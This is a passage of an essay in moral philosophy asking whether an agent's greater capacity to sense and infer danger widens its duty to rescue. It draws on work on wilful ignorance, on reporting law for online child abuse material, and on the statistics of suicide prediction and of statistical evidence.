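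The reply is correct, so the arithmetic doesn't prevent the company from finding the furnace. But somebody still has to choose what to compare, and that choice affects which dangers the company finds. Sorting by address would miss a contaminated baby formula that had made one child ill in each of thirty towns, whereas sorting by product might reveal it. How long the company keeps its records also matters. If the help desk deletes the resident's question before the permit arrives, the company never holds all three records at once.

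Whether Premise 2 is true therefore depends on an agent's tasks, filters and memory, which the agent or its designers chose. If those stay fixed, greater inference power probably brings more knowledge of danger, as it does for the translator. But anyone who can change them can also change how much the agent learns.

### Three kinds of avoidability

Knowledge of danger can be more or less avoidable:

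- It is *unavoidable given the task* when the agent cannot do the work properly without it. The translation service could avoid learning of the threat only by translating badly or refusing the message.
- It is *avoidable by design* when the agent could do the same work with a system that never draws the conclusion. The information company can serve both estate agents and householders while keeping permits and questions in separate databases.
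- It is *avoidable only by looking away* when the agent already suspects a particular danger. A clerk has seen the recall notice and the permit, wonders whether they explain the resident's headaches, and closes the file.

The same measure can be an ordinary design choice or a way of looking away, depending on when and why someone adopts it. If a company separated its databases years ago for security, that was an ordinary design choice. But a manager is looking away if he separates them the day after the clerk mentions the house because he doesn't want to hear any more about it.

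### Wilful ignorance

The law has a well-developed account of deliberately avoiding knowledge. In *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch (2019) imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to raise the matter again. His suspicion was correct, but strictly speaking he never knew that the tests were faked.

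Sarch defines a person as *wilfully ignorant* of a fact if she has a sufficiently serious suspicion of it and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to find out. She need not think it likely. Sarch suggests that suspecting a 30 or 40 per cent chance that a suitcase contains drugs is clearly enough, and that the threshold may depend on how much harm is at stake. Someone who meant to check but forgot is careless rather than wilfully ignorant.

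American courts often accept wilful ignorance in place of knowledge. Agule recounts the leading case in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell money to drive a car into the United States. Jewell suspected that something was wrong, looked the car over briefly, found nothing and set off. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana behind the rear seat, and a court convicted him of *knowingly* possessing it. The usual justification is that a wilfully ignorant offender is as culpable as one who knows. Another reason is that if ignorance always excused, people could profit from crime by taking care not to ask questions.

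Sarch thinks this is true only of offenders who culpably breach a duty to inform themselves. Agule describes that duty as concerning risks that people create themselves. Jewell was about to carry the drugs, and the chief executive was selling the cars. The clerk did not install the furnace or seal the vents, so Sarch's argument does not obviously apply to her or any other bystander.

The duty of easy rescue gives a more direct reason to blame her. If a two-minute phone call might save a life, a serious suspicion is reason enough to make it. Koplin and colleagues similarly think that someone who hears a possible cry for help should walk to the bridge and look. This duty to check arises from suspicion rather than knowledge, so it goes slightly beyond premise 1. People who reject a general duty to search can accept it, because it applies only once they suspect a particular danger.

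Greenberg, in *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, offers another explanation, which also works for bystanders. He suggests that ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. A driver who runs over a dog asleep under his car can say he didn't know it was there. A drunk driver may not know about the dog either, but he hit it because he was drunk. Similarly, if the clerk closed the file because she didn't want the bother of helping, her ignorance doesn't explain why the resident got no warning, since she wouldn't have helped anyway.

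Sarch would extend the law further. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), he points out that lawyers and accountants have incentives to remain ignorant of their clients' fraud, and that the law has few tools against people who recklessly stay ignorant without consciously trying to. He would sometimes treat repeated recklessness of this kind as knowledge. He would also attribute knowledge to a company whose employees culpably keep one another ignorant, which might cover managers who make sure nobody reads the safety log.

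Agule objects to the idea that missed opportunities add up to something like knowledge. He imagines Jewell driving more than 100 kilometres from Ensenada, unable to discover what is in the car but repeatedly thinking that it probably contains drugs. Jewell has many chances to stop, but he never keeps himself ignorant, and it seems wrong to convict him of a crime that requires knowledge. Agule also asks why the law should pretend that people know things they don't, when it could punish the reckless act as recklessness. In morality, at least, we don't need to pretend, because we can say that the clerk did not know the resident was in danger and was wrong not to find out.

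### Can ignorance be wilful without a suspicion?

The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland argues in *Willful Ignorance* (2016) that people can be wilfully ignorant of wrongdoing they don't suspect. Building on work by Michele Moody-Adams, he discusses a mother who never asks how her son can afford expensive gifts, and who doesn't want to learn that he deals drugs. On his account, people are wilfully ignorant of a truth about wrongdoing if they could and should have considered it but did not, because knowing it would be inconvenient. If suspicion were required, he argues, shoppers who worry about slave labour could be wilfully ignorant while those who never think about it could not, though both could easily learn more.

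If Wieland is right, a company that never connected its databases because it finds warnings a nuisance might be wilfully ignorant. But his account requires that the agent should have considered the matter, and he assumes that people should know a fact if it would show them a duty they already have. Shoppers plausibly have a duty not to buy the products of slavery, whether or not they have checked. But if the duty to rescue begins only with knowledge, the company has no duty yet for the connected databases to reveal. Wieland's account therefore fits harms that people help to cause better than dangers they might avert.

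Bruno (2024), in *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?*, considers people who avoid information so that nobody can blame them later. In his example, Terry unfollows his favourite singer because she has taken up activism and he would rather not learn what is wrong with his habits. He misses her post about child labour at a shoe company and buys the company's shoes, by which time he cannot find out the truth. His mistake seems to be that he made his duty impossible to know, but he might also have avoided learning that doing so was wrong, and the same problem would then arise for that avoidance, without end.

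Bruno's solution is that someone shirks only if they have considered that the information might matter morally. Terry is to blame for taking what he knew was a moral risk. Tammy skips the evening news to keep her mind clear for an exam, with no idea that it might bear on her duties, so she is blameless even if the broadcast contains the same facts.

Like Terry, designers of large systems cannot claim that the thought never occurred to them, because they know that some of their millions of users will be in danger. But Bruno assumes that a shirker has no good independent reason to avoid the information and must make an extra effort to avoid it. Designers often have such a reason, and not collecting data is usually less work than collecting it.

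### Is privacy protection a form of wilful ignorance?

Three common designs limit what a company can learn. *End-to-end encryption* scrambles a message so that only the people in the conversation can read it, not the company carrying it. *Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping no more data than a task needs. *Purpose limitation* means using data only for the purpose the company collected it for.

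A useful test is whether the company would still have good reason to choose the design if knowing about danger created no duties. Encryption passes easily, since it protects patients, journalists and people with violent partners from criminals, governments and the company's own staff. Data minimisation usually passes too, because it leaves less for thieves to steal. It is therefore legitimate to delete all questions after thirty days, but deleting one resident's question after a clerk has raised the alarm is a way to avoid knowing about the danger.

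The case for purpose limitation depends more on what the company does with the rest of its data. A payroll firm that uses bank details only to pay salaries has a good reason not to study employees' spending for signs of illness. But suppose a company analyses private messages in detail to sell advertisements, then claims it can't act on a suicide threat it finds in them because of privacy. Acting on the threat would add little to the intrusion it has already made, so its restriction looks more like a way to avoid trouble than a way to protect users.

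Encryption also fails to meet Sarch's definition of wilful ignorance. If one message in a million shows a child in danger, a company that declines to read a given message has no serious suspicion about it. Wieland's shopper, by contrast, knows that 10 per cent of a firm's goods come from slavery-like conditions and buys one without checking. A company that carries ten billion messages a day can expect about 10,000 of them to show a child in danger. It knows this, but it would have to search the messages to find out who the children are.

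This doesn't settle whether encryption is justified. A company can adopt it for honest reasons and still give too little weight to the children it will no longer find, particularly if it is switching off a detector that worked. People can object that the company has struck the wrong balance between privacy and safety without accusing it of trying not to know.

### What the law does about the incentive not to know

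A duty triggered by knowledge gives people a reason to stay ignorant. They seem to respond to such reasons even when little is at stake. Wieland notes in *Responsibility for strategic ignorance* that many participants in laboratory studies avoid learning how their choices affect others so that they can act selfishly.

American law on child abuse material leaves online providers with much of this incentive to avoid knowing. Under section 2258A of Title 18, whose current text appears in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report apparent offences "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of them. The law doesn't require companies to monitor or scan what their users send, so a provider that never looks has little to report and little risk of a fine. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* puts the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to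 report at $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. Fines for repeat offences can reach $1 million.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) also required providers to report apparent offences ("shall") but only allowed them to report signs that one was planned or imminent ("may"). The legal duty was therefore weaker in some of the cases where a warning could do the most good.

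In the European Union, too, Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) prevents governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor content or look for illegal activity. A company that hosts other people's content generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, so it could lose that protection by checking. Article 7, which Busch (2023) calls a Good Samaritan rule, reduces this incentive not to look. A company doesn't lose the protection merely because it checks voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. It must still act quickly on any illegal content it finds.

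Article 18, adopted by the European Parliament and Council, comes closest to a duty of rescue. It requires a hosting company to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and the company cannot wait for certainty. But the danger must come from a crime, so a faulty furnace would usually not count. Article 18 also does not require the company to look for such information.

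Other EU rules can forbid companies to look at private messages at all. Since December 2020, privacy law has barred messaging services from scanning for child abuse material except under a temporary exemption. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and the EU restored it that July. It will now last until 3 April 2028, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The restored exemption no longer covers "communications to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", in the wording of the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). France expressed serious concern about this exclusion in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026).

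### How scanning choices change the number of reports

A company's knowledge of danger depends partly on how hard it looks, not only on how much data it handles. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 sent any reports that year, and five of those sent more than 75 per cent of the total. Differences in size and kind of service explain part of this concentration, but companies also differ in how hard they look. For example, 78 companies use NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints, which lets software recognise known abuse images. A company that relies only on such a list will miss new images, however many it stores.

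Changes over time are more revealing. When the EU ban on scanning first took effect in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 per cent until the exemption came in, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Encryption seems to have had a similar effect. NCMEC counted 36.2 million incidents in 2023 and 29.2 million a year later, according to the NZ Herald, and Facebook's figures fell the most. The comparison allows for a change that let companies bundle related reports. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the most likely cause of the fall was the end-to-end encryption that Facebook began to introduce in December 2023.

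The EU exemption lapsed in 2026, but German federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips about child abuse a month in June, apparently unaffected by the change (Meister 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). Some companies may have gone on scanning without clear legal permission, and some tips may have come from services that the ban did not cover. We therefore can't predict how much companies will find from the law alone.

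Legal duties can also raise the number of reports even if detection does not improve. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended mandatory reporting to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent the following year and reports of trafficking by 323 per cent. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the new law.

None of these figures measures how many children are in danger. NCMEC passed on about 53,000 of its 2025 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the rest concern old images that people keep sharing, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

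## When a prediction of danger amounts to knowledge

Capable agents learn of most dangers through predictions, which can be wrong, so an alert that someone may be in danger is not by itself knowledge that she is. An agent that can sense and infer more will make more predictions, but premise 2 of the expansion argument is true only if the agent also gains more knowledge. Whether it does depends on how often its predictions are right, and perhaps also on the kind of evidence behind them.

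### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

In the furnace case, we assumed that the records left no serious doubt. Now suppose the company's records cover ten million people, 100 of whom will die of carbon monoxide poisoning this week unless someone warns them. The *base rate*, the share of the population in danger, is 1 in 100,000. The company's detector flags 99 of these 100 people. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of people not in danger whom it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged people who are in danger.

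If the false alarm rate is 1 in 100, the detector flags 99 people in danger and about 100,000 who are safe. Precision is about 0.1 per cent, so any one alert is almost certainly wrong, even though the detector is right about 99 people in every 100. The table shows what happens as the false alarm rate falls.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | about 100,100 | 0.1% |
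| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 199 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 109 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 100 | 99% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of endangered people whom the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When a danger is rare and a detector catches nearly every case, about half of its alerts are correct if its false alarm rate equals the base rate of the danger. The rarer the danger, the lower the false alarm rate must be for most alerts to be correct.

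The formula does not include the size of the population. If the company buys a rival with similar customers, it will watch 20 million people, 200 of them in danger. The detector will catch 198 of them and raise about 200,000 false alarms. The company will have twice as many alerts, but each will still have one chance in a thousand of being right. If the new customers instead heat their homes with electricity, precision will fall.

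An agent can also use greater sensing power to improve its predictions by learning more about each person. Suppose the company adds another source of evidence that is as accurate as the detector and makes unrelated mistakes. Only about 1,000 safe people will then trigger both, and precision among people who trigger both rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent. A third such source raises it to 91 per cent, and a fourth to 99.9 per cent. In practice, though, sources often make mistakes about the same people. If one source is based on complaints of headaches and another on purchases of painkillers, a resident with migraines will trigger both.

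If the duty to rescue requires near certainty, it can appear suddenly as accuracy improves. Suppose the company counts as knowing only when at least 95 per cent of its alerts are right. With six false alarms in the whole population, 94.3 per cent of alerts are right and the company knows of nobody in danger. With five, 95.2 per cent are right and it knows of 99 people, though it would have to warn 104 because it can't tell which five alerts are false. Real detectors usually give scores rather than yes-or-no answers, so the clearest cases would pass the threshold earlier and the number of duties would rise steeply rather than all at once. The rise would still be very uneven. The false alarm rate could improve a thousandfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, without creating any duties, and the next hundredfold improvement would create nearly all of them.

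### How precise suicide prediction is

Researchers have tried to predict suicide for decades, so their results give a good idea of how well detectors of a rare danger work in practice. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms flagged about 45 per cent of those who later died by suicide and about 5 per cent of the rest. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 6 per cent for suicide and 17 per cent for self-harm that led to hospital treatment.

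These averages cover very large differences between populations. Spittal and colleagues calculated the precision of a hypothetical algorithm slightly better than the averages they found. It is ten times as likely to flag someone who will come to harm as someone who will not.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
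| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The same algorithm is correct for one in every 1,000 people it flags in the general population and for about two in three of those it flags in the group at highest risk. The proportion of cases in a sample also explains some impressive published results. One study in the review reported 90 per cent precision for self-harm among 600 children at emergency departments, using an algorithm about as accurate as the hypothetical one in the table. The sample had been chosen so that 47 per cent of the children were cases.

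Predicting *when* someone will die is harder still. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modelled predictions about patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, holding accuracy fixed. They estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, about 660 over a week and about 4,600 over a single day, because very few people die on any given day. This is a problem for the expansion argument, since the duty of easy rescue is strongest when the danger is immediate. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* found the same pattern when it tested a transformer, the newer type of neural network behind chatbots, on American veterans. Of the 5 per cent of patients the model ranked at highest risk, 1.6 per cent died by suicide within 180 days, but only 0.19 per cent did so within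 seven.

Precision has not clearly improved much over the years. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3 per cent of high-risk predictions were false alarms, a precision of 3.7 per cent. The 6 per cent in the 2025 review comes from different populations and periods, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both are far from certainty.

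Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and judged that five predicted well, although researchers had tested only 14 on new data and every study developing a model had a high risk of bias. In the tests on new data, the typical model gave a higher score to someone who came to harm than to someone who did not about 81 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the low precision figures, because so few people come to harm that a model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

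Teismann and colleagues think that the limit on prediction is structural rather than technical, so even a much more capable agent would face it. They report that more than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone, and that 11 to 17 per cent of people who attempted suicide said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. No agent can infer facts that leave no trace in its data. But most models in these reviews use health records, insurance claims and official registers, so their results don't limit what an agent with other data could know. Someone who describes a plan for tonight provides much better evidence than a list of past diagnoses.

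Precision here measures how often flagged people go on to harm themselves, but people can be in danger without coming to harm. A man who walks onto thin ice is in danger even if the ice holds, and a passer-by who shouts to him has made no mistake. Similarly, a patient with a 6 per cent chance of dying within a year is plausibly in serious danger now. Teismann and colleagues discuss an approach that asks clinicians to describe the suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour already present, instead of predicting what will follow. A clinician can know that a patient has a plan and the means to carry it out without knowing whether she will do so.

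An agent can sometimes know the size of a risk, too. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* presents two models, one for people with bipolar disorder and one for people with schizophrenia and related conditions. Both are well *calibrated*, meaning that the predicted probabilities closely match how often suicides occur. But their precision, the share of flagged patients who die by suicide, is low at every threshold. If such a model estimates a patient's risk at 2 per cent, her doctor may well know that her risk is about 2 per cent. But everyone has some risk of dying, so somebody must still decide how large a risk must be to count as danger.

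### Whether statistics alone can give knowledge

Some philosophers would say that even a detector with 99 per cent precision gives no knowledge about a particular person if it relies on *purely statistical evidence*, meaning evidence that bears on her only through how common something is in a group she belongs to. The dispute began in law. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine that a bus injures someone. In one version, a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony but usually refuse to rely on the market share, though the probability is the same.

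The discomfort remains even at higher probabilities. Ross (2021), in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, discusses a case in which 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard and 99 of them attack a guard. The last prisoner knew nothing of the plan and could not have stopped it. There is no other evidence about who did what. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that basis.

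Enoch and colleagues trace the reluctance to something more general than law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets and has not heard the result does not seem to *know* that she has lost. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does seem to know, even if misprints make her just as likely to be wrong. The two cases differ in how her belief depends on the facts. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number and she would have changed her mind, whereas the odds would have been the same whether or not she had won.

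Enoch and colleagues call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of cases it catches.) A finding based on the witness is sensitive, since she would probably not have named Blue Bus if the bus had been red, but a finding based on market share is not. They argue that a sensitive belief is better as knowledge, other things being equal, but do not insist that all knowledge must be sensitive.

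The furnace records contain both kinds of evidence. If there were no gas in the house, the resident would probably not have headaches that go away at work, so her question makes the company's belief sensitive. The recall notice and the permit would be in the files either way. If she had no headaches, but 97 per cent of houses with that furnace and sealed vents had a dangerous leak, the company could be 97 per cent confident about this house, but only because of the group it belongs to. If sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, the company would not know that anyone there was in danger.

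A belief can also be sensitive when it comes from a detector with low precision. The detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would most probably not have flagged a given person if she had been safe, at least if it responds to her actual situation and not just to her age or address. A belief based on its alert would therefore be sensitive, yet it would be false 999 times in 1,000. So sensitivity is not enough for knowledge, and a theory that uses it must also require a high probability that the belief is true.

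The American philosopher Sarah Moss explains the legal cases differently. She argues that legal proof requires knowledge and that degrees of confidence can be knowledge, so a civil court could know that a company is probably liable. In her account, statistics alone do not amount to proof because of a moral norm she calls the rule of consideration. Under this rule, when we form beliefs about a person, we should often keep in mind that she may be an exception to the statistics about people like her. Jurors who take seriously the possibility that this prisoner is the innocent one do not know that he is guilty. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects the account because so much of it depends on this norm.

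Moss's idea would help a defender of the expansion argument in one respect, because the company could know that a resident is *probably* in danger long before it could know that she is in danger. But premise 1, as it stands, requires knowledge that someone is in danger. The rule of consideration also seems much less pressing in a rescue. The resident may well be an exception, but that gives the company no reason not to warn her.

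### Why rescuing on statistics differs from convicting on them

The 97 per cent case is a good test because almost everyone would agree that the company ought to send the warning. The objections to convicting a prisoner on statistics do not seem to excuse the company for keeping silent about the gas. There are several kinds of objection, and most lose their force when the question is whether to help.

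In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Fisher and Spectre themselves doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers which of two legal systems they would choose for their children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge, while the other doesn't require knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They call a preference for the first "knowledge fetishism". It would be at least as strange for a rescuer to let more people die so that she could be sure of knowing that those she saved were in danger.

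Enoch and colleagues distrust statistical evidence in court because of its effect on incentives. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or sneak in. If 98 per cent of the crowd have sneaked in and courts convict on that basis, they will convict him whether or not he pays, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to pay. The law deters people only if their punishment depends on what they do. Warnings about gas are not meant to deter anyone, and residents' expectations about being warned do not determine whether their furnaces leak. Enoch and colleagues add that relying on statistics may not look suspicious in some decisions about allocating resources or taking precautions against harm.

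Ross argues that statistics should be used even in some lawsuits, because refusing to use them can wrong the injured. Many labourers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had worked for several negligent employers and could not show whose asbestos had made them ill. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* and later cases, British courts let them recover compensation from an employer that had materially increased their risk. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a court divided liability among the manufacturers according to their market share. Some defendants would inevitably pay for harm they had not caused, but the victims would otherwise have received nothing.

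Ross limits his argument to civil law, where courts treat wrongly holding a defendant liable as roughly as bad as wrongly clearing one. In criminal law, convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. In an easy rescue, failing to act when someone is in danger is much worse than acting needlessly. If acting wrongly is ten times as bad as wrongly failing to act, one should act only when the probability that action is warranted is above about 91 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing a gas leak is a thousand times worse than sending a needless message, it is about 0.1 per cent.

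However, this reasoning covers only rescues in which errors do little harm. Teismann and colleagues note that patients whom clinicians classify as at high risk of suicide may lose some freedom of movement, wait longer for trauma treatment, or lose access to parts of the mental health system. Yet about 95 per cent of these patients will never die by suicide. Sending the police to someone's door can also frighten or humiliate a person who was safe. When the danger comes from someone else, a rescue may amount to an accusation. A translation service that warned the woman whose husband had bought a gun would do little harm if it was wrong, but if it had him arrested, the reasons for refusing to convict on statistics would apply again.

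The comparison with courts therefore leaves a defender of the expansion argument in an odd position. Statistics can make a rescue obligatory, but if they don't provide knowledge, then knowledge is not what creates the duty. The defender could reply that a high enough probability simply is knowledge, whatever its source. That would bring the 97 per cent case under premise 1, at the price of saying that lottery players know they have lost. (Whether an inferred danger has less moral weight than one the agent sees is a separate question.)

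### Knowing that someone is in danger, and knowing who

Even the crudest detector lets the company know for certain that someone on its list is in danger. Of the 100,100 people it flags, about 99 will die unless they are warned. But the company does not know that any particular person on the list is in danger. Philosophers call the unknown people in danger *statistical victims*, and contrast them with *identified victims*, whom the agent knows individually to be in danger.

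The phrase "knows that someone is in danger" in premise 1 could cover statistical victims or only identified ones. If it covers statistical victims, premise 2 becomes almost trivial, because any company with ten million customers knows, even without a detector, that some of them are in mortal danger this week. Greater capability would then add little to what the company knows, though it would make helping easier, because warning 199 people takes less work than warning ten million. If premise 1 covers only identified victims, as the harbour case suggests, the company gains knowledge only when precision becomes high.

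People often feel a stronger duty to identified victims, and will spend far more to free one trapped miner than to prevent several deaths by making mines safer. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), the philosopher Norman Daniels discussed whether they are right. One consideration is how concentrated the risk is. The trapped miner faces near-certain death, while each person a safety measure would protect faces only a small risk, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Daniels thought reasonable people could disagree about how much this matters.

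If concentration of risk is what matters, better inference gradually turns statistical victims into identified ones. Before the company has any detector, each customer's risk is 1 in 100,000. For people flagged by successively better detectors, it becomes 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 2, then 99 in 100, and no point along the way is an obvious place for a duty to begin. The company had everyone's name and address from the start, but the detectors give it a way to separate people who need help from those who don't.

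Better inference cannot identify every victim, though. The residents with leaking furnaces are already breathing the gas, so the company could discover who they are. A town deciding whether to put traffic lights at a dangerous junction may know that someone will die there next year without them, but who dies will depend on journeys that nobody has yet planned. The philosopher Caspar Hare discusses a deeper uncertainty in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) and later work. If the town never installs the lights and three people die, we may still not be able to say who would have been saved. Lights would have altered the timing of thousands of journeys, so other people might have met at the junction and crashed instead. It may be true that fewer people would have died with the lights, but not true of any particular victim that she would have lived.

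If there is no fact about whom the lights would have saved, even an agent with perfect records and unlimited computing power could not say who it was, so the victims remain statistical. Someone might also conclude that the town wronged nobody, or at least that no particular person has a complaint against it, but the limit on what the agent can know does not depend on that conclusion.

An agent can often help a group without finding out who in it is in danger. Someone who knows that a child has hidden in one of ten rooms of a burning house can open all ten doors. Because prediction is so unreliable, Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm and offer all of them effective aftercare. Nielssen and colleagues likewise argue for an adequate standard of care for all patients instead of special measures for those who seem to be at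 high risk. In these cases, the hospital can act on what it knows about the group and doesn't need better inference about individuals.

### A duty triggered by expected harm

The alternative is to drop the requirement of knowledge. On an *expected-harm* view, an agent ought to act whenever the probability of preventing a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of acting. If *p* is the probability that a person is in danger, *h* the harm that a warning would prevent if she is, and *c* the cost of sending it, the agent should warn her when

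*p* × *h* > *c*.

The required probability is then *c*/*h*, which can be tiny when the harm is great and the warning is easy to give. Koplin and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about the possible cry for help by the river. The value of *c* must include the harm done by false alarms, and across very many alerts these burdens can add up in ways the formula for a single alert does not show.

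Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a model with low precision can still be useful. They cite a study of suicide prediction in American primary care that estimated how precise a model must be for different responses to be cost-effective. At an assumed false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a safety plan with follow-up telephone calls required a precision of only 0.07 per cent for suicide deaths, or about one correct alert in 1,400. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. A model that is right once in 1,000 alerts would therefore justify the safety plan and calls but not the therapy. Cost-effectiveness is a standard for spending health budgets rather than a definition of moral duty, but the example shows that no single level of precision is right for every response.

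The expected-harm view and a view that requires knowledge give very different results for the gas detector. Suppose that knowledge requires 95 per cent precision, and that a warning is so easy to send that it is worth sending to anyone with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in danger.

| Detector | Warnings owed if the duty requires knowledge | Warnings owed if expected harm is enough |
|---|---|---|
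| None | 0 | 0 |
| False alarm rate of 1 in 100 | 0 | about 100,100 |
| False alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 199 |
| False alarm rate of 1 in 10 million | 100 | 100 |

With the crudest detector, the company owes about 100,100 warnings even though it knows of no particular person in danger. Having more information has increased its duties without increasing its knowledge of individual dangers. This is the best argument that greater capability increases what an agent owes, and it applies at levels of accuracy that today's detectors reach.

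The table also shows that the number of duties can fall as accuracy improves further. Once the company can tell who is safe, it owes far fewer warnings and still reaches 99 of the 100 people in danger. If information takes no resources to gather, having more of it never reduces the good an agent can expect to do, because the agent could ignore it. But the agent may do that good by helping fewer people, each of whom needs the help more.

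A defender of the expansion argument who adopts the expected-harm view has given up premise 1, because knowledge no longer triggers the resulting duty, which can require an agent to warn people who are almost certainly safe. One could reply that the company still acts on knowledge, since it knows that each flagged person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in danger. The law sometimes works this way. In *Osman*, the police had a duty if they knew of a real and immediate *risk* to someone's life. But a stroller who has not looked behind the reeds also knows that there is some chance of a child in the water. He is excused because that chance is low compared with the trouble of checking, not because he lacks knowledge.

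The formula also applies to looking for danger, because a search imposes a burden and has a chance of preventing harm. If the burden is small enough and the search is likely enough to save someone, an agent that ought to maximise expected benefit in this way ought to search. Many supporters of a limited duty will dislike this consequence. They could add a rule that agents need only weigh risks they have already estimated, and never have to look for new ones. The rule would restore the old limit, but it would need a separate justification, such as privacy or the freedom to pursue one's own aims, because it doesn't follow from weighing probability, harm and burden.

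## Whether inferred danger counts like danger that is seen

According to premise 3 of the expansion argument, knowledge that an agent reaches by inference triggers the duty to rescue just as observation does. We can test this by comparing two cases in which the agent is equally certain, which sets aside the objection that inferences go wrong more often than eyesight. Suppose the sailor above the harbour looks out on a hazy evening and is 95 per cent sure that she has just seen a dinghy capsize. She is also 95 per cent sure, from a missed radio call, the tide and an offshore wind, that a second dinghy is drifting out to sea with its crew aboard. One call to the lifeboat station would save either crew.

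If premise 3 is true, the two crews have equal claims on her. She should accept as much trouble for one as for the other, and if she has time for only one call, having seen the first crew gives her no reason to prefer it. Someone who rejects the premise could still hold that she owes the unseen crew some help, but less, so that a smaller inconvenience would excuse her.

### The case for parity

Seeing a danger already involves interpreting it. People who are drowning often cannot wave or shout, so a trained lifeguard may recognise trouble where a parent with the same view sees a child playing. The lifeguard knows more because she infers more from what she sees, and it would be strange if that made her duty weaker.

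The victim's need also stays the same however the rescuer learns of it. A blind man who hears a splash and then choking has as much reason to help as a sighted man beside him. A walker who passes a pond without knowing that a child is drowning behind the reeds does no wrong. But if he notices small boots on the bank, a fishing net floating away and bubbles rising behind the reeds, and concludes that a child has gone under, few people would think that not having seen the child excuses him from helping.

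The American philosopher Peter Unger used a pair of cases to test whether distance matters, and they bear on inference too. *Fellow Strangers* (Hartford, 2021) retells the first, in which a driver meets a wounded man at the junction of two desolate roads. Taking him to hospital would soak the fine upholstery of the driver's vintage car with blood, which would be expensive to repair. Almost everyone thinks the driver must take him anyway. In the second case, CB Radios, the driver is ten miles away and learns of the injured man over citizens' band radio, a short-range system motorists use to talk to one another. Unger expected readers to condemn a driver who stayed away in this case as well.

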